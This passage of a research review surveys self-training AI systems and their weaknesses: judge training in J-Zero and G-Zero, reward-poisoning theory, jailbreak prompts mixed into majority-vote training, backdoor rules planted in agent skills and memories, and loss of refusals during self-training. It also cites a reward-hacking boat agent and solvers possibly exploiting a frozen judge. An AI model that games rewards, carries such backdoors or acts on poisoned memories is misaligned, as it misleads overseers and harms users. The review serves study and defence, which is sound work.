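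The judge's own scores play no part in these labels. For a task $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the judge's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_J = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)\big],$$

where $J$ is the judge's score before conversion and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the same preference formula that Motif used.

For a request to write a coffee shop's marketing plan, the judge might give the assembled plan 1.0 and the direct one 1.5. The difference of −0.5 implies a probability of $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$ that the assembled plan is better, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the assembled plan's score relative to the direct plan's. If the scores become 1.6 and 1.2, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

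The size of each correction depends on how strongly the judge disagrees with the label. The push on the score difference is one minus the probability, or 0.62 in this example. If the judge already scores the expected answer 3 points higher, the push is only 0.05. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a wrong label produces a larger correction in a judge that ranked the answers correctly than in one that ranked them incorrectly.

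### What training the judge added

Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning, and on three without them, including AlpacaEval and a creative writing test. They compared it with R-Zero, which rewards majority answers, and G-Zero, which uses hints instead of a judge. The table shows average scores for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

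| Method | Checkable, 4 billion | Uncheckable, 4 billion | Checkable, 8 billion | Uncheckable, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

J-Zero beat R-Zero by an average of 4.2 points on checkable benchmarks and 8.0 on uncheckable ones across the two model sizes. With the smaller of the two, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round and then declined. J-Zero's lead over R-Zero was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at 1.1 points on checkable benchmarks and 0.3 on uncheckable ones.

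These comparisons combine the effect of having a judge with the effect of training it. To separate them, the team ran J-Zero with a frozen judge. This version nearly matched the full system for three rounds, then levelled off. The team also repeated the comparison with a smaller judge. All the scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter solver.

| Judge | Benchmarks | Frozen judge | Trained judge |
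|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Checkable | 52.72 | 54.38 |
| 8 billion parameters | Uncheckable | 16.37 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters | Checkable | 52.06 | 52.62 |
| 3 billion parameters | Uncheckable | 19.58 | 22.33 |

Training the judge helped in every comparison, but it accounts for only part of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. With the larger judge frozen, J-Zero still beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable benchmarks and 3.7 on uncheckable ones. Training that judge added 1.7 and 4.4 points, respectively.

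Chu and colleagues argue that the solver plateaus because, once it reaches the limit of the frozen judge's ability, the judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The results with the smaller judge do not fit this explanation well. If the judge's ability set the limit, the smaller frozen judge should have produced a weaker solver, but its solver scored 3.2 points higher on the uncheckable benchmarks. The difference may be due to chance, since the paper gives only one score for each setting. It is also possible that the solver was exploiting the frozen judge, in which case training the judge would help by changing what the solver could exploit.

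EvoRS provides separate evidence that the timing of changes matters. Its scoring model stays frozen, but every five training steps an AI designer can revise the criteria, the scoring method and the way scores are combined. The system tries each revision on recent answers and keeps the old version if none is better. On a roleplay test, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.9 to 65.7. When Li and colleagues trained the model with the final version of the scoring system from the start, it scored 60.6. The solver evidently benefited from rewards suited to its current weaknesses.

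AI models also scored J-Zero's uncheckable benchmarks. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain on them came from AlpacaEval, where its win rate rose from 6.2 to 28.6 percent with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes self-preference bias, the tendency of AI judges to favor their own answers. A preference for Qwen's style probably doesn't explain J-Zero's lead, because the other methods in the table started from the same Qwen models. A more serious possibility is that the training judge and the benchmark judge both favor certain kinds of answer, and that J-Zero's solver learned to produce them. Human ratings would help rule this out. The gains on checkable benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement, since those benchmarks have reference answers or explicit rules.

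### When the expected order is wrong

J-Zero's labels depend on assumptions about how each answer was made, which can be wrong for a given pair. In the coffee shop example, the user also asked about opening a second location after six months. The proposer's five subtasks cover the shop's selling point, audience, prices, social media and partnerships, but not the second location. The assembled plan could therefore miss a requirement that the direct plan meets, unless the proposer adds it when combining the parts.

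Chu and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 choose the better answer in each pair. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9 percent of the labels that favored the solver over the proposer, but only 21.1 percent of those that favored the assembled answer. Since the judge trains on equal numbers of each, about 55 percent of its first-round labels were right by this measure, close to the 50 percent expected from random labels.

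The assembled answers lost most comparisons until the fourth round, then improved and eventually won 70 to 80 percent. Chu and colleagues' explanation is that splitting up a task helps only when the solver can reliably answer the parts. Meanwhile, agreement with the other kind of label fell to about 66 percent, probably because the tasks had become hard for both models. The two kinds of comparison therefore complement each other over the whole run, but in the early rounds, comparisons with the assembled answers mostly trained the judge to rank answers in the wrong order. A simple remedy would be to leave the assembled answers out until they start to win, but detecting that would require an outside judge.

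Despite the early errors, the judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose steadily from 92.6 to 94.0 percent over the run. The largest gain, from 85.1 to 89.9 percent, came on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style. This is good evidence that the judge did not simply learn to favor long or elaborate answers, which would have been an easy way to recognize an assembled one. Bad labels may have done less damage because the judge was trained on only about 500 comparisons per round.

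The judge's high initial accuracy also shows how much J-Zero depends on earlier data. The paper's title describes self-improvement "from Zero Data", and the system does invent its own tasks, but Skywork-Reward-V2 had already been trained on a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI systems. Reward models of this kind also have biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs designed to isolate superficial features and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. J-Zero's experiments show that a good judge can keep improving inside the loop, but they do not test whether the same comparisons could turn an untrained model into a judge.

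### Hints in place of a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a judge by comparing answers written with and without a hint. The proposer writes a task and a short hint. For a resignation email, the hint might be to thank the manager for specific experiences and offer help with the transition. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, and DPO then trains it to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. The aim is for the solver to write equally good answers later without any hint.

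The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the solver's predictions. If $a$ is the answer without the hint, made up of $T$ tokens, then for a task $q$ and a hint $h$

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the solver assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, $\delta$ would be $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$. The proposer's reward is $\delta$ minus deductions for long hints and repetitive tasks, so the reward favors hints that make the solver's original answer less likely.

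A large change need not be an improvement. A hint to write the resignation email in rhyming verse could produce a high $\delta$ and a worse email. Huang and colleagues prove that the solver approaches the best possible policy under simplified conditions, but the proof assumes that few of the preference labels are wrong. This assumption holds only if the answers with hints are usually better, which $\delta$ does not measure.

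The proposer trains to make $\delta$ as high as possible, but the system partly guards against extreme hints by discarding the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$. Huang and colleagues argue that hints with a very high $\delta$ may give away the answer or push the solver too far from its usual behavior. The filter helped only slightly. After one round, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.96 with the filter and 34.65 without it, up from 33.95 before training.

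A second round brought the average to 35.43, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 42.77 to 43.90. On AlpacaEval, with another Qwen model as the judge, the Llama model's win rate rose from 24.1 to 27.9 percent, but the Qwen model's fell from 8.9 to 8.5. R-Zero lowered both models' averages in these tests, whereas Chu and colleagues found R-Zero slightly ahead of G-Zero. The two papers used different benchmarks and training settings, so it is unclear which of the older methods is better.

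G-Zero and J-Zero both assume that a hint or splitting up a task will produce a better answer. When it doesn't, G-Zero trains the solver directly on the mistaken preference. J-Zero first trains a judge on many comparisons, so isolated errors may partly cancel out before they reach the solver. Consistent errors, such as those in J-Zero's early rounds, do not cancel out in this way.

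## Outsiders who plant tasks in the training stream

The wrong labels in J-Zero's early rounds were accidental, but an outsider can introduce errors on purpose. Agents that gather their own training material are exposed to this because much of it may come from users, websites or shared libraries that nobody has checked.

An attacker may change the rewards, for example by giving false feedback. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) mentions the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. An attacker may also alter the answers that a checker treats as correct, add tasks to the training pool, or tamper with the records of past work that an agent learns from.

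### How much a reward has to change

Zhang and colleagues treat reward poisoning as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the learner by adding an amount $\delta_t$ to the reward at each step $t$. Their learner uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the total reward it expects from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The attacker can see this table and tries to minimize

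$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\big[Q_t \notin \mathcal{Q}^{\dagger}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_t| \le \Delta.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the current table, $\mathcal{Q}^{\dagger}$ is the set of tables that would produce the behavior the attacker wants, and $\Delta$ is the largest change the attacker can make to a single reward. The sum counts the steps on which the current table does not yet produce the behavior the attacker wants.

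With a discount factor $\gamma$, changes to later rewards count for less, so in the long run an attacker can shift any estimate by at most $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The worst case is that the estimate for the right action falls by this amount while the estimate for a wrong one rises by it. If the right action is worth $g$ more than every other action in every state, the two thresholds are

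$$\text{safe if } \Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}, \qquad \text{open to attack if } \Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gap of 1, the learner eventually settles on the right behavior if the changes stay below 0.05, however the attacker chooses them. If the changes can exceed 0.95, an attacker can force the wrong behavior on all but a finite number of steps. The theorems don't cover limits between 0.05 and 0.95.

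For a task that ends after a single answer, $\gamma$ is effectively 0 and both thresholds equal half the gap. A pass-or-fail check has a gap of 1, so both thresholds are 0.5. By these formulas, an attacker who can reverse every result changes the reward by 1, which is twice both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between right and wrong actions, but this helps only if the size of the attacker's changes is limited.

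The attacker's knowledge also affects how long an attack takes. If the attacker always changes the reward for the same action in the same way, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the learner has to reach the relevant ones by chance. An attacker who watches the learner's table can lead it to those states, and the number of steps then grows only polynomially. The proof requires that the attacker can make larger changes to the rewards and has few target states.

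### When a false reward looks the same as a true one

An analysis that assumes each change to the reward is small leaves out some of the most damaging cases. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Its observed reward was high, but the reward its designers intended was close to zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent can learn when the observed reward may be wrong by any amount. Their analysis covers bugs and faulty sensors as well as attackers.

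Without further assumptions, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. For any environment with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a possible second environment in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, but corruption keeps every observed reward the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true total of 80 over 100 steps in one, it earns 20 in the other. Every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

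An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still lose an average of 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1, even if it can reach every state and stay there, most states are rewarding, and at most two out of ten are corrupt. These natural assumptions do not help much because the agent still has no way to find out which states are corrupt.

An agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward from a source other than that state. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, called rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that false reports come from at most one room.

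| What the agent can observe | Reports in room A | Reports in room B | True rewards (A, B) still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Both rooms from either room | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second case, any other answer would mean that both rooms' reports were false. More generally, if at most $q$ sources can be corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state has either a source known to be safe or more than $2q$ sources. With more than $2q$ sources, the honest ones outnumber the corrupt ones. For example, if two sources could be corrupt, a state without a source known to be safe would need at least five.

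This condition also distinguishes the Python interpreter from a majority vote. The interpreter is close to a safe source for the output of a well-behaved program. A majority vote over sixteen attempts by one model guarantees the right answer only if at most seven can be wrong, and in the earlier example 12 made the same mistake. Sampling more attempts would not help, because the number of wrong ones would grow too. An attacker with many fake accounts can defeat a vote among users for the same reason.

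Everitt and colleagues also suggest adding randomness to the agent's choices, so that it does not always pursue the highest observed reward. This partly protects the agent if states with high true rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Practicing against an attacker

Training can give an agent trusted information that it will lack later. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a small transformer to choose actions from a history of actions and rewards. While simulated attackers learned to falsify those rewards, the transformer learned to pick the best action anyway, using correct answers that the experimenters supplied. After training, its weights stayed fixed, and it learned about each new problem only from the history it was given.

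The main test used five slot machines with different average payouts, and the attacker could alter 40 percent of the rewards over 500 steps. The table shows regret, the total payout lost compared with always choosing the best machine.

| Learner | No attack | Random changes | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Same transformer without that training | 11.5 | 37.2 | 63.6 |
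| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 34.2 | 106.3 |
| A method designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 31.8 | 86.0 |

The trained transformer's performance fell far less than the others' under a trained attacker, but was slightly worse when there was no attack. It did no better than the others against random changes, so it seems to have learned to undo a particular kind of poisoning. When the attacker could adapt to the transformer's choices, regret rose to 88.1, which supports this interpretation. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack to 21.3.

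In a small grid world, the advantage over a standard learning algorithm nearly disappeared (an average reward of 242 versus 237), although that algorithm needed 100 episodes of practice in each new world. For systems that set their own tasks, a bigger obstacle is the need for correct answers during training. When the experimenters replaced 30 percent of the correct answers with the second-best choice, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

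### Jailbreak prompts in a majority-vote system

Attackers could also target answer labels. Plesner and colleagues' tests with random errors give only a rough idea of the risk. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that some earlier studies reported robustness because supposedly wrong labels were in fact correct. It also argues that random noise is a poor model of checkers that give the same verdict every time. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer whenever the task comes up. Neither paper tested a deliberate attacker, who could also choose which labels to change.

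Even if the rewards and labels were protected, outsiders could still tamper with the tasks. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), poisoned training prompts alone can plant hidden harmful behavior in a model, even when a program checks the answers. Systems that reward agreement don't have a program checking the answers.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some of the training questions in such a system are harmful. They used TTRL, the majority-vote method, to train five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They then mixed in jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. They added 60 of these for every 100 mathematics problems, making them 37.5 percent of the mixture. The table shows how often each model complied with other harmful prompts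 from the same collection, before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

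Khattar and colleagues conclude that this training strengthens whatever behavior is already dominant. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this conclusion well, since its compliance fell from 36 to 2 percent on one collection and rose from 82 to 94 percent on another. Overall, however, the results in the table support the conclusion much more strongly for refusal than for compliance. Compliance fell in 11 of the 12 cases where a model initially refused most requests, and stayed at 1 percent in the other. It rose in only one of the three cases where a model initially complied with most requests.

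The way TTRL counts votes helps explain this. For these prompts, the system took the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end with the same stock words, so their votes add up, while harmful responses end in many different ways and split the vote. If six of 16 responses are refusals with the same ending and ten comply with ten different endings, the refusals win by six votes to one. GRPO then gives each refusal an advantage of +1.29 and each compliant response −0.77, although most responses complied. This may be how the smallest Qwen model went from 74 percent compliance to none.

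The gains in mathematics shrank in all 15 settings, even though the team trained longer so that the models saw as many mathematics questions as before. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 24.0 to 37.7 percent when it trained on mathematics alone, but reached only 32.3 to 36.0 percent with jailbreak prompts in the mixture. The Llama models finished below their starting accuracy in eight of nine settings, and the largest model's accuracy fell to zero in one of them.

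In the training logs, models reused the same phrases on unrelated questions. One Llama model often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0" when the answer was something else. A model that gives stock replies to everything will rarely comply with a harmful request, so some of the apparent improvement in safety may be a loss of ability.

Compliance with harmful requests also rose in all five models, by between 2 and 16 percentage points, when Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless requests to the mathematics set instead of jailbreak prompts. They suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more likely to follow harmful ones too. Self-training can therefore make models less safe even without an attacker.

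The team also tried prompts that combined a harmful request with a mathematics question. The largest Llama model's compliance on a separate set of harmful prompts rose from about 1 percent to 45 percent, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 3.3 percent. When the harmful requests came from another collection, the same model's compliance rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its original level.

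A simple filter gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number. In the one model tested, it worked against plain jailbreak prompts: the model's refusals did not change, and it kept its gains in mathematics. The filter failed against the combined prompts because the responses to those also contained a number. It checked only whether the answer was a number, but training reinforced the whole response.

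### Harmful rules in an agent's own skills

Many newer agents improve without changing their weights. After a batch of tasks, a language model reviews them and records the lessons as skills, stored instructions that the agent loads for similar tasks later. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted tasks can lead an agent to write harmful rules into its skills. The rules form a backdoor, meaning the agent behaves normally until a later task contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

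The assumed attacker knows how the agent improves itself, can read its practice tasks and can add as many as 20 more with reference answers. The attacker cannot see or edit the agent's skills, its logs or the tasks it will face later, and does not know which language model the agent runs on. But the attacker must be able to attach the trigger to a later task, which rules out some uses of the attack.

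In the main test, the attacker tried to make the agent complete the task but also do something extra, such as directing the user to a malicious link. Across four self-improvement systems and three sets of tasks, the attack succeeded on an average of 79.6 percent of tasks that contained the trigger, with results ranging from 59.3 to 100 percent. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 1.1 percentage points lower than after clean training, so a routine performance test would probably not reveal the attack.

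A harder goal was to make the agent give wrong answers. On questions about tables, the attack turned 80.0 percent of the answers that an agent running on Kimi-K2.5 would otherwise have got right into wrong ones, and 54.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within 0.2 points of normal. The rule that led to the wrong answers had no visible effect until the trigger appeared, which may explain why self-improvement did not remove it.

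In most of these tests, the attacker prepared the tasks on a copy of the victim's system with the same language model, which is more than the threat description allows. Attacks were about as successful when the models differed, averaging 84.6 percent, although the attacker still knew which self-improvement system the victim used. Lin and colleagues left testing defenses for future work.

### Checking where a lesson came from

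Evidence about defenses comes from related attacks. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who contributes records of completed work to a shared pool. When three of 30 records came from the attacker, the harmful instruction ended up in the skill built from them in 546 of 600 trials. In a system that analyzes successes and failures separately, this happened in 369 of 600. The instructions contained harmless placeholders and no agent carried them out, so these figures measure only whether the instructions entered the skill.

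In one set of trials, attacks with one supporting record succeeded 5 times out of 25, while attacks with three succeeded every time. This weakness is hard to avoid because a system that learns from experience has to ignore one-off events and rely on repeated ones, and an attacker can create repeated events.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested a rule based on who supplied the evidence. A lesson needs support from at least three users in three distinct groups, no group may supply most of that support, and closely matching text counts against the lesson. The rule blocked all 25 poisoned skills that had previously got through. It also accepted the one legitimate lesson in the test, but one case is far too few to estimate how often the rule would reject useful lessons. The test took the grouping of users as given. Under Everitt and colleagues' condition, three sources are enough only if at most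 one is corrupt, so an attacker with several convincing accounts could still succeed.

A source check also requires the agent to keep a record of where its information came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that this record often disappears when an agent summarizes what it has read. For example, a web page might recommend a certain workflow, and the agent might store this as the user's usual workflow. A text filter would find nothing suspicious in the summary. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the memories, up to 93.3 percent of attacks led to an unauthorized action, and a content filter still let 51.8 percent through in a test based on realistic tool use.

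Xu and colleagues store the source of each remembered claim as a separate label that the language model cannot edit. A claim can have no more authority than the least trusted source behind it, and risky actions such as purchases or password changes require a recorded confirmation from the user. In their tests, the method blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and still allowed confirmed ones. They assume that the platform assigns every label correctly and that the attacker can neither forge a label nor trick the user into confirming. The check also applies only to risky actions and not to the agent's beliefs, so it would not stop an agent from misreporting a figure because of a poisoned rule.

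### Reviewing and removing what an agent has stored

Another option is to inspect the skills themselves. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that look up skills in a shared library and write new ones modeled on them. When a planted skill contained harmful code, the agents copied that code into a new skill on 20.3 to 41.8 percent of tasks, depending on the model. The table shows how well common checks detected the planted skills and the copies.

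| Check | Planted skills caught | Harmless library skills flagged | Copies caught | Agents' harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known harmful names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a small change to the attack | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

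The code scanner worked until the attacker made a small change. After that, it flagged harmless skills written by agents more often than harmful ones, as did both classifiers. The prompt-injection classifier flagged 11% of the harmful skills and 43% of the harmless ones, giving it a Youden's index of −0.32, where flagging at random would score about 0.

Simply deleting the planted skills was not enough either, because the copies stayed in the library and agents continued to imitate them. Three of the six models were still producing harmful skills after five rounds, and one did so on 68 percent of tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula from the study of epidemics. If agents retrieve a harmful skill $q$ times per round on average, copy it with probability $c$, and a share $\phi$ of the copies stays in the library, each harmful skill leads to

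$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

new ones in the next round. With two retrievals, a 60 percent chance of copying and 90 percent survival, $\rho$ is 1.08 and the number tends to grow. The formula is only a rough guide. It predicted continued spread for one model, but its copies competed with one another for retrieval and died out.

A defender can reduce either $c$ or $q$. One defense added a four-line warning to the agent's instructions, telling it not to reproduce suspicious boilerplate from retrieved skills. This cut the share of affected tasks to at most 1.8 percent in the main test and 6.7 percent (one task out of 15) in the worst case. Agents completed about as many tasks as before, and the warning also worked against several reworded attacks. However, the defense still relies on the model to follow the warning, and the people who wrote the warning also designed the attack.

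The alternative is to quarantine every new skill until a trusted reviewer signs it. Agents cannot retrieve unsigned skills, so $q$ falls almost to zero and the copying stops. Quarantine does not remove the first planted skill if it is already in the signed library, and the reviewer has to recognize harmful skills that automatic checks miss. It also slows self-improvement to the pace of review, which gives up part of the reason for building such an agent. Wu and colleagues recommend the warning where no trusted reviewer is available.

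*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) points out that a poisoned memory can look like any other to an AI auditor until something activates it. The paper proposes weakly activating memories to expose the poisoned ones, then forgetting only those. Attackers can also target a defense that learns. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that writes new rules after observing real attacks. An attacker can provoke it into writing a rule that still blocks those attacks but persistently stops the agent from doing some of its legitimate work.

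If an agent learns a poisoned lesson, the operator needs a way to undo it. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping reversible versions of each skill and recording the evidence and contributors behind every change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

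Wu and colleagues' results suggest that rollback has to remove both a poisoned skill and everything the agent derived from it. Models trained by majority vote are harder to repair, because the planted prompts and the useful questions change the same weights. The operator would have to return to an earlier copy of the model and lose whatever it had learned since. To choose that copy, the operator needs to know when the poisoning began, and accuracy on ordinary tasks may not reveal the poisoning if the harmful behavior appears only with a trigger.

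## Loss of safety behaviour during self-training

Khattar and colleagues' tests with harmless requests showed that self-training can make a model less safe without any attacker. Late in training, developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals. When the model then trains itself, it earns reward only for solving tasks, none of which calls for a refusal. The reward for solving tasks therefore conflicts with the earlier reward for refusing, which no longer acts on the model.

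Suppose an update moves the model's weights $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ in the direction $g$ that improves its task reward. For a harmful request $x$, the log-probability of refusing changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x) \approx \eta\; g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x).$$

An update can make the model more likely to refuse, less likely, or neither, and the task reward does not depend on this change. If developers still rewarded refusals, a later update would correct a decrease. Without that reward, small decreases can add up over hundreds of steps. Decreases also seem more likely than increases, because every rewarded answer is an attempt to do what the prompt asks.

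An agent that learns through memory does not change its weights, so it keeps its refusal training. But each new request comes with notes on tasks the agent has completed, and these notes can outweigh that training.

### Training on harmless tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of loss in existing systems. They first compared four models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes and solves its own coding tasks, with the same models before that training. The first three tests in the table give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered safely. The last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

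| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not reported |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not reported |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

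HarmBench has 400 requests, so the smallest drop on it amounts to 18 answers and could be partly chance. But every score fell, including those on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. The steepest drop was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. Those requests describe a function for the model to write, so they resemble Absolute Zero's own tasks more than the requests in the other tests do, which may explain the steeper drop. RedCode-Gen counts only clear refusals, so a model that writes useless code also scores worse.

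To see when the two 7-billion-parameter models lost their safety behaviour, the team repeated their training for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over the whole run, which is consistent with small changes adding up.

The same study also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains on increasingly hard tasks that it generates itself. Before this training, it refused a request to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers. Afterwards, it opened an image editor and typed a caption. Across 140 test cases, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. In the cases involving phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent, although each type of risk had only about a dozen cases.

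Some of that increase reflects greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose by 18 to 28 percentage points, depending on the program, and an agent that can finish more tasks can finish more harmful ones. However, greater skill does not explain why the agent refused less often, and a separate measure of whether it intended to do something unsafe also worsened for most types of risk.

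### Is self-generated training to blame?

The Absolute Zero models had little safety training to lose because they started from pretrained models, which have not been through the stage where developers usually teach refusals. Before self-training, between 18 and 45 percent of their answers on the first three tests were unsafe. A pretrained model may also pass a safety test by rambling, in which case learning to answer the question would lower its safety score.

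Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, addressed this problem by starting with three small assistants that refused 96 to 99 percent of 520 harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a method for improving mathematical reasoning. Refusal rates fell to roughly 70 to 75 percent in every case, mostly in the first 200 steps. This is much stronger evidence that self-training can weaken refusals a model has already learned.

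It is less clear that self-generated tasks cause the loss of safety behaviour. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the tasks and solutions from one Absolute Zero run. They then trained the original 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate the correctly solved examples, without reinforcement learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, a larger drop than after self-play, which left it at 63.5 percent. The model had written the tasks in both cases, so the comparison shows the effect of the training method, not of who wrote the tasks. Testing whether self-generated tasks matter would require the same reinforcement learning on similar tasks written by people, which Shao and colleagues did not try.

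Other work suggests that models can also lose safety behaviour when training on tasks they did not generate. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines safety loss after harmless reasoning training generally, and cites research showing that fine-tuning changes weights on which safe behaviour depends. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, self-training on mathematics alone also barely changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

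The subject of the tasks can't fully explain this disagreement, because Liu and colleagues saw large losses with EVOL-RL, which also trains on mathematics. The studies used different models, amounts of training and safety tests, and any of these differences could matter. Together they show that harmless training tasks do not guarantee a safe result, and that a large loss is not inevitable.

### Memories of completed work

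The largest loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues found came from giving an agent a memory of its own experience. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and summarised its experience as written strategies. With these in its prompt, it solved 60 percent of the problems, up from 46 percent, but its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Attacks succeeded on 20.6 percent of the requests, up from 0.6 percent, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still did not produce working malware.

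The new prompt was also longer and included an instruction to use the agent's past strategies to complete the current task. Either change might have reduced refusals, whatever the strategies contained.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of harmless web and household tasks and then tested them on harmful ones. Unsafe behavior increased for all seven models on all three tests. To check whether the added length caused the increase, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length for five of the models. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks on which three of these five models behaved unsafely.

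| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |

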